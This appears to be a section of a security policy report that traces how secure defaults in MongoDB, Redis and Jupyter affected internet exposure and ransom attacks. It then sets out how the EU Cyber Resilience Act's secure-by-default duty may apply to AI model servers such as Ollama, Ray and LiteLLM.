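In February 2012, Shtylman argued in the bug report *mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default* that MongoDB should open a server to the network only if the user asked for it. MongoDB took just over two years to act, according to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* (2015). From version 2.6.0, the packages for the main Linux families listened only on loopback by default, but other builds kept the old default.

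This first change did not visibly reduce exposure. Shodan counted nearly 30,000 open MongoDB servers in July 2015 and at least 35,000 that December. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported that the most common version among them was 3.0.7, released after the change. Shodan suggested that people were overriding the new default, or upgrading but keeping their old configuration files. Some may also have installed a build that the change did not cover.

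Around New Year 2017, attackers began deleting data from open MongoDB servers and leaving notes demanding bitcoin for its return. SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) reports that the number of victims grew from 200 to 27,000 in nine days. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) describes a January scan that found about 56,000 MongoDB servers, half of them already held to ransom. A second wave in September hit 26,000 servers within days, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017).

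By then, MongoDB had already extended the loopback default to every build. *Bind to localhost by default* records the decision in May 2017 to make the change, first in development version 3.5.7 and then in 3.6. In installations that relied on the old default, applications on other machines could no longer connect, and neither could the other members of a replica set, a group of servers that keep copies of the same data. To restore access, an operator had to list the addresses the server should listen on or use a new setting that made it listen on all of them. MongoDB also added a start-up warning that explained how to do this.

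The new default did not require a login, even when the operator opened the server to the network. Eliot Horowitz, MongoDB's chief technology officer, defended this in The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017). He said that "we can't help you at that point" if people turned on networking without authentication, but that they would have to do it consciously. A user then noticed that MongoDB's instructions for opening the server did not include a warning to set a password first. The MongoDB release notes now include one.

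Open MongoDB servers have since become much rarer. Attackers had taken half of the 56,000 servers that Rapid7 found, so at least 28,000 must have been open in January 2017. In *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, Morag (2026) found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet but only 3,100 without access controls, a fall in open servers of at least about 89% over nine years.

The loopback default can't directly explain why most of those 200,000 servers are closed. Any server visible to outsiders is listening beyond loopback, so something else must be blocking access, most likely a login the operator set up. Having to change a setting may have led some operators to MongoDB's security checklist. But the ransom attacks also gave every operator a reason to add a password, and owners of wiped servers may have taken them offline. As with Ollama, scans can't count the servers that the default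 kept private.

Leaving a server open is still dangerous. Attackers had wiped 1,416 of the 3,100 open servers (45.6%) and left ransom notes. Rapid7 found a similar share, 50%, in 2017.

### Redis: a refusal that explains itself

Redis keeps data in memory so that applications can fetch it quickly. Its developers intended it for trusted networks, and it originally accepted commands from anyone who could connect. The security firm BinaryEdge found 35,330 open Redis servers in August 2015, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015).

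That October the lead developer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, published a demonstration of how an outsider could gain control of a whole machine through Redis. Redis let any client change where it saved its data, so an attacker could make it overwrite the file that lists which keys may log in through SSH. Attackers soon used the method. Duo's *Over 18,000 Redis Instances Targeted by Fake Ransomware* describes one such campaign.

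Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, added a note to the same post to announce protected mode, which arrived in Redis 3.2. If the operator has set neither a password nor a bind address, Redis accepts commands only over loopback. It still accepts connections from other machines, but replies with an error that gives the reason and lists ways to allow access. An application on another machine cannot use Redis until the operator sets a password, chooses a bind address or turns protected mode off.

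Daily counts of exposed Redis servers show why it is easy to give protected mode too much credit. Fiebig and Feldmann tracked these servers from February 2015 to April 2016 in *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores* (2016). The number rose by about 62 a day until early November, when news sites reported Sanfilippo's demonstration. Within a month, it fell to less than a third of its previous level. In January it began to rise again, by 109 a day.

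That fall came before Redis 3.2. Memcached, a similar program that the attack did not affect, showed no comparable fall in exposure. Fiebig and Feldmann concluded that administrators' awareness of a serious problem lasted about a month. Someone who compared only the summer of 2015 with a year when protected mode existed could easily mistake the effect of publicity for the effect of a default.

Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive Internet Exposure of Redis* (2020) later found 102,801 Redis servers. About 75% required a login, 13% returned their version without one, and 9% refused the request because of protected mode. Protected mode was therefore keeping strangers out of roughly 9,300 servers that operators had left reachable without a password, or about 41% of all such servers. Strangers could probably use the other 13,400.

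This is useful evidence that the new default protected some servers, but 41% is not the default's overall success rate. Some operators probably saw the error and set a password, which moved them into the 75%. Others switched the protection off, and some of the 13% would have been running versions older than 3.2.

The raw totals show no steady improvement. Trend Micro reported more than 8,000 exposed servers in 2020 (*More Than 8,000 Unsecured Redis Instances Found in the Cloud*). Censys (2022) counted 39,405 servers without a login, slightly more than BinaryEdge had found before the change. More than a third of the servers Censys counted were in one network belonging to the Chinese cloud company Tencent. The companies used different methods, so the figures can't establish that exposure rose fivefold in two years. If Redis use grew, the share of servers left open could also have fallen even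 if the total did not.

Memcached is a rough comparison because it had no protected mode. BinaryEdge found 118,000 exposed memcached servers in 2015, and Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive Internet Exposure of memcached* (2020) found 68,337, a fall of 42%. Attackers could use memcached to flood other networks with traffic, which gave hosting companies their own reason to block it. Exposure can therefore fall a long way for reasons unrelated to a program's default login.

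### Jupyter: a token most users never typed

According to Jupyter's documentation, the developers added a login because anyone who can use a Jupyter server can run code on the machine. They introduced the login token in version 4.3.0 and followed it with 4.3.1, both covered in Jupyter's *Security release* (2016). There is no good count of attacks on Jupyter before the change.

The token required no extra work from most people because Jupyter normally opens the user's browser itself. It creates a random token at startup and includes it in the address it opens, which logs the user in. Someone who switches browsers, or starts Jupyter without one, sees a login page. A link containing the token appears in the terminal, and a short command prints it again. Programs can send the token in a request header. If the operator has set a password, Jupyter uses that instead.

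Some users still had trouble. In *jupyter prompts for password* (2016), a user got in by pasting the token but then could not run any code in the notebook. A developer acknowledged that several people had reported problems since the release. Necromuralist (2016), in *How Do You Disable Authentication*, explained that the notebooks were quick sketches on a computer with only one user account. Necromuralist started Jupyter without opening a browser, which bypassed the feature that made the token easy to use.

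Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) provide the best measurement in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*. They scanned the public IPv4 internet on 3 June 2021 and found 9,549 Jupyter Notebook servers, of which 313 (3.3%) let anyone in. Very old versions made up less than 5% of all servers but 80% of the open ones. By these figures, more than half of the very old servers were open, compared with about 0.7% of the rest.

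The paper is inconsistent about which Jupyter versions the open servers ran. According to one passage, the problem lay with versions from before the token. According to another, most open servers ran releases from slightly after the change, when the token was already on by default. That would mean many owners had turned it off. In both accounts, open servers were rare among recent releases. Karl and colleagues found many complaints from people who had lost access to notebooks they had used for years. An accepted Stack Overflow answer with more than 80,000 views explained how to remove the password completely, though it described this as "very unsafe".

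Neglect by owners probably isn't the only reason open Jupyter servers were concentrated in old releases. Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, is a good comparison because it had kept its insecure default. If neglect alone explained the Jupyter result, Hadoop's open servers should also have been concentrated in old releases, but they were spread fairly evenly across old and new ones.

The same scan allows a comparison between programs:

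| Program | Secure by default? | Servers found | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Yes | 706,235 | 0.1% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Since 4.3 (2016) | 9,549 | 3.3% |
| Jenkins (builds software) | Since 2.0 (2016) | 2,440 | 3.3% |
| JupyterLab (Jupyter's newer interface) | Yes | 1,369 | 3.9% |
| GoCD (builds software) | No | 587 | 6.1% |
| Zeppelin (notebooks) | No | 1,033 | 7.9% |
| Nomad (manages clusters) | No | 1,231 | 59.2% |
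| Hadoop | No | 923 | 60.2% |

The programs with secure defaults had lower rates, but their users differ too. A company that runs Kubernetes may have security staff, while a student who runs Zeppelin probably doesn't. JupyterLab and Zeppelin do similar work, and their rates differ by only a factor of two. The percentages are also shares of exposed servers, not of all installations.

Later figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Hou and colleagues found a 14% response rate for Jupyter, but that figure covers all versions and many kinds of request, so it is not evidence that the token stopped working.

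### How exposure came back

Containers caused some of the clearest failures. In 2021 the developer of the news reader NewsBlur moved its MongoDB database into a container on a new server. The host's ufw firewall was supposed to admit only NewsBlur's own machines, but Docker opened the port to the internet. NewsBlur's *Story of a Hacking* (2021) reports that an attacker deleted the data about three hours later. *Self hosted MongoDB breached and encrypted* describes a user who started a MongoDB 7.0 container without a login, trusted ufw to block the port, and woke from a nap to find the database gone. MongoDB had adopted the loopback default long before version 7.0, but that default did not protect this user.

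Container images also spread the old setting. Over three months, Morag found 763 images on Docker Hub, a public library of images, that configured MongoDB to listen on all interfaces. Most looked like personal experiments, but people had downloaded two of them more than 15,000 times each. The setting alone does not expose a database, because someone must also publish the container's port, as with Ollama's image.

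Redis's official container image turns off protected mode, which would otherwise refuse connections from applications in other containers because they don't arrive over loopback. Van der Waa made the same change to a development setup at Arch Linux in *fix(docker): don't run redis with protected mode*, and judged that it had "no security implication". That is reasonable for a private test network, but people who publish the official image's port on a rented server get the same setting.

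One proposed compromise was to let protected mode accept connections from private addresses as well as loopback. This would allow containers to connect to each other, but Docker can make outside connections appear to come from private addresses, so Redis could accept those too.

Templates have the same effect on newer software as defaults. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, attributes most unauthenticated exposure to three recurring lines of code, which make the server listen on all interfaces, accept browser requests from any website, or run without authentication. Current templates make these the easiest choices. The census recommends changing the templates, since a developer who copies one may never separately decide about access.

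A new default also doesn't protect software that nobody updates. Karl and colleagues tracked the 4,221 open servers of all kinds they had found, and more than half were still open four weeks later. Owners had updated only 2.4% of them. Another 3.2% had become secure and stayed online, though some of those may have been blogs that an attacker had finished setting up. Cloud companies can prolong the problem by offering outdated images, which Shodan suspected was one reason it found so many old MongoDB servers.

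### Which designs work across several machines

Redis sends its error message to the person trying to connect. A remote MongoDB user sees only "connection refused", while the explanation appears in the server's own output, perhaps on a machine they are not looking at. A model server could easily copy Redis's approach, because it can include an explanation when it refuses a web request. Between machines in a cluster, the message would end up in a log. It would help people find the fault faster, but somebody would still have to configure each machine.

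The advice in the error message matters as much as how clear the message is. Sanfilippo (antirez) describes people who install Redis on a rented machine, find that they can't reach it and open the port to everyone. If the error message lists a quick way to disable protection next to the instruction for setting a password, some of them will disable protection.

Jupyter's generated token also works in containers because it does not depend on the caller's address. Jupyter's own images print the token in the start-up log, so a user can publish the port and still require a login. Tokens are much less convenient across several machines, because the program that creates the token can open a browser on its own computer but can't deliver the token to a worker on another. Ray's token authentication has the same problem. Even so, a server that checks tokens can accept a connection from a colleague's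 laptop and refuse one from a stranger's, which neither loopback nor protected mode allows.

MongoDB's single documented setting is the easiest of these designs to use in a cluster. An operator can add it to the configuration that every machine already receives, and list private addresses instead of opening all interfaces. But the setting opens the server to other machines without requiring a login. A vendor could make the server refuse to start on an outside address until a login exists, as OpenClaw does. Operators of a replica set or a GPU cluster would then have to distribute a credential as well as an address. Teams with automated installation could do both in the same step, while someone connecting two machines by hand would also have to copy the credential.

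## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: secure defaults as a legal duty

MongoDB, Redis and Jupyter adopted safer defaults by choice. From 11 December 2027, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will require companies that sell software in the European Union to ship it securely configured. The Act will apply to many companies that make money from AI servers. Foundations that support free software will have much lighter obligations, and volunteers who publish it without earning from it will have none.

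It is unclear whether a supplier can meet the duty by telling users to keep a server on a private network. Such an instruction seems unlikely to be enough if the server accepts commands from any machine as soon as it is installed.

### The duty and its dates

The Act covers "products with digital elements", which include almost any software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. Annex I, reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to supply these products "with a secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and to protect them against unauthorised access, for example with a login. These requirements apply only "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so the Act does not require every server to listen only on loopback or use a password.

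As an exception, the manufacturer of a tailor-made product and its business customer may agree on a different configuration. For example, a company that builds a cluster for one hospital could agree with it to leave out the login because the hospital's network is closed. Someone who downloads a standard package has made no such agreement, even if the manual mentions a closed network.

| Date | What starts to apply |
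|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess whether products comply |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including secure defaults |

The law firm DLA Piper gives all three dates. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Act as changed, but the consolidated version still carries the original publication date of 20 November 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital rules. Eight months later, its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* repeated the September 2026 and December 2027 dates.

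The reporting duty already applies to products that were on the market before December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

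The two reporting triggers are separate. Fermigier (2026) explains in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, that a severe incident can consist of malicious code running in the product or on users' systems, even if nobody has identified a flaw. A manufacturer that regards a missing login as a design choice, as Anyscale did with Ray, might still have to report a campaign like ShadowRay. The altered LiteLLM packages also fit this description of a severe incident. The March 2026 packages appeared before the reporting duty began, but version 1.107.0 was published after it, on 21 October.

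### Three suppliers

| Supplier | Role under the Act | Must ship secure defaults? | Must report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that sells a product built on a free AI server | Manufacturer | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes |
| A foundation that supports an open-source engine | Open-source steward | No | To the extent that it takes part in development |
| A volunteer who publishes a server and earns nothing from it | None | No | No |

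Suppose the company sells an office appliance that runs Ollama behind its own chat page. The company is responsible for the whole appliance, including the parts it did not write. The Act's preamble suggests checking each component's history of security updates, looking the component up in vulnerability databases or running tests on it. Ollama has no login, so the company would have to add one or block other machines from reaching Ollama's port. If the company finds a flaw in Ollama, it must fix the flaw in its own product and tell Ollama's maintainers.

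A database check could still miss a risky default, such as Ray's missing login, which OSV lists for only two versions.

The foundation is a steward if it gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and helps keep the project going. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and may not label the software with the CE mark, a declaration that a product meets EU rules. A company can also be a steward, but an individual cannot, because only legal persons qualify.

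The volunteer falls outside the Act because the work is not commercial. Publishing regular releases or accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not change that. The Act could apply if the volunteer charged more for support than it cost to provide, used the program to sell other services, or required users to hand over personal data for unrelated purposes. OpenClaw would probably have been outside the Act when Peter Steinberger released it as a hobby project.

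Many AI servers come from companies that give away a program and sell something related to it. Ollama's free program, for example, gives access to the company's paid cloud models. The Act's preamble lists a platform through which a manufacturer "monetises other services" as a sign of commercial activity, so Ollama may well count as the manufacturer of its free program. Version numbers below 1.0, which both Ollama and vLLM use, are unlikely to exempt them from the Act's requirements, because companies may release unfinished software before it complies only for as long as they need to test it.

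The official translations of the Act differ on who can be a steward, which matters for LiteLLM because it has both a free and a paid edition. The English version requires a steward to be "other than a manufacturer", which seems to rule out any company that manufactures anything. The French version excludes only the manufacturer of the supported product. Fermigier reports that the Commission's guidance is more permissive than either, because it lets one company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of the free edition of the same program.

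Under that reading, a company could owe secure defaults to its paying customers but not to everyone else. A company that builds its paid and free editions from the same code may still find it easier to change the default in both. The guidance is not binding, and the Commission can revise it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which published an industry coalition's assessment of the guidance, lists steward status among the unresolved concerns.

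The Act does not regulate the people who run servers. According to a working group of the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation, installing or configuring existing software for a client is a service. A consultant who sets a client's Ollama server to listen on all interfaces therefore does not become its manufacturer, and presumably neither does someone who publishes an unsafe installation guide. Many Ollama servers became reachable in these ways, so the Act will address some causes of exposure only indirectly, by changing the software that consultants and guide writers start from.

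### Hosted services

The Act covers remote processing only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or had someone design it. If Ollama counts as a manufacturer, its cloud models probably meet this test, because the local program cannot offer them without the company's servers.

A company that only sells access to models on its own machines is in a different position because its customers receive a service, not a product. A separate law, the NIS2 Directive, sets security rules for cloud companies of medium size or larger. Anyscale's hosted version of Ray would probably fall mainly under that directive. The industry coalition complains that the Commission's guidance leaves some cloud services exposed to both sets of rules.

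### What official advice asks of suppliers and operators

Official advice on AI servers has mostly addressed operators. In April 2024, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. They advised these organisations to require a login on exposed interfaces, encrypt connections and isolate the storage that holds model weights. In May 2025, several of the same agencies published *AI Data Security*, which focuses on the data used to train and run models.

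In 2023, the US agency CISA and its foreign partners urged software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. They also proposed replacing hardening guides, which explain how to lock a product down, with "loosening guides", which explain how to open it up and what the risks are. By these definitions, Ray's instructions for building a closed network are a hardening guide, while Redis's error message works as a short loosening guide.

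ENISA's *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026) turns this approach into checklists for small and medium-sized manufacturers. ENISA links its recommendations to the Act's requirements but states that they are not legal guidance. Several of them apply directly to AI servers:

| ENISA's recommendation | Software that follows it | Software that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Give each installation its own secret | Jupyter creates a random token at each start | Some LiteLLM servers accept a well-known master key |
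| Block outside connections until the user has set up security | OpenClaw will not start beyond loopback without a login | Ray 2.60 can start a cluster with no login |
| Limit management functions to trusted networks | OpenClaw's control page listens on loopback by default | LiteLLM normally serves administration and prompts at one address |
| Warn users when a setting weakens protection | Ray warns that a cluster has no token | Ollama gives no warning when it listens on all interfaces |

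Ray appears in both columns because ENISA recommends more than a warning. ENISA says a product should not enter normal operation until the user has completed the essential security steps, and that users should not be able to skip them.

### Can documentation satisfy the duty?

Suppose a company sells a cluster tool that listens on all interfaces and runs any job it receives. Its manual requires a private network, as Ray's documentation does.

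The company could argue that its risk assessment justifies this design. Under the Act, manufacturers must consider a product's intended purpose and operating environment. If the tool is meant for trusted users on a closed network, the network controls access and a login adds little. The Act is also technology-neutral, so it does not require a password rather than a firewall. ENISA recommends trusted networks for management functions, and buyers of a cluster tool are more likely than households to have an administrator who can set up such a network.

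The main argument against the company is that the duty applies to the configuration it ships, which a sentence in a manual doesn't change. The risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable use, and after two published campaigns against open Ray clusters, the company could hardly call an exposed cluster unforeseeable. The Act still applies to a tool on a private network because, under its preamble, manufacturers should secure even products that connect to other networks only indirectly. ENISA's reason for secure defaults is that they "reduce reliance on user expertise", and the manual depends on that expertise.

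The case against the manufacturer is stronger when job submission requires no login, because a login adds little overhead and without one a stranger can take control of the whole cluster. The manufacturer can more easily defend leaving unencrypted the partial results that GPUs exchange when they share a model, since encrypting that traffic can slow the model badly and the risk assessment can document this. It could still require the operator to enter a private address before the machines connect.

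The question may not arise for Ray itself, because its maintainers plan to turn on token authentication for every cluster in version 2.61, which could be released well before December 2027.

Standards may eventually give companies a clearer answer. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first one appeared on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 others are in preparation. That standard sets out general principles, and later ones will give detailed requirements for particular kinds of product. The Commission's examples include operating systems, browsers and password managers, but not AI servers. Makers of AI servers may therefore have to rely on EN 40000-1-4, a planned standard for generic security requirements that two European standards bodies list in their programme (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

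Until then, the best available interpretation is the Commission's guidance, which includes 67 practical examples. Jones Day expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to consult the guidance, although they don't have to follow it.

### Objections from open-source developers

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, open-source developers warned that a loose definition of "commercial activity" would give unpaid developers the duties of a manufacturer, along with the paperwork and legal risk.

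The final text addresses much of this. People who contribute code to a project they do not control have no duties under the Act. A project does not become commercial just because a company pays for some of its development, and hosting code on a public repository does not by itself count as supplying a product. Stewards cannot be fined, and small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

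Companies that count as manufacturers are also liable, under a separate EU directive, for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. Failing to provide security updates could lead to such a claim. A company that builds on free software takes on this risk for code it did not write.

The burden of compliance is harder to judge. Fermigier found that ENISA's reporting platform opened without any way for software to submit reports, so staff must type each one into about 20 fields. They also cannot attach files. In *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026), Thompson considers the reporting duty approachable, though many more requirements are still to come. The Open Source Security Foundation has warned that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the Act or unaware of it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware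 of Cyber Resilience Act*).

The Act does not settle who pays maintainers for the extra work. A manufacturer that checks a free component may send its maintainers questions, flaw reports and requests for evidence, but the maintainers have no duty to answer. The Act allows for voluntary security attestations, which manufacturers could finance for the free components they use, but no such scheme existed in September 2026. A company that needs a login in a free AI server may have to write one itself, and the project's maintainers can still reject it, as Ollama's did in 2024.
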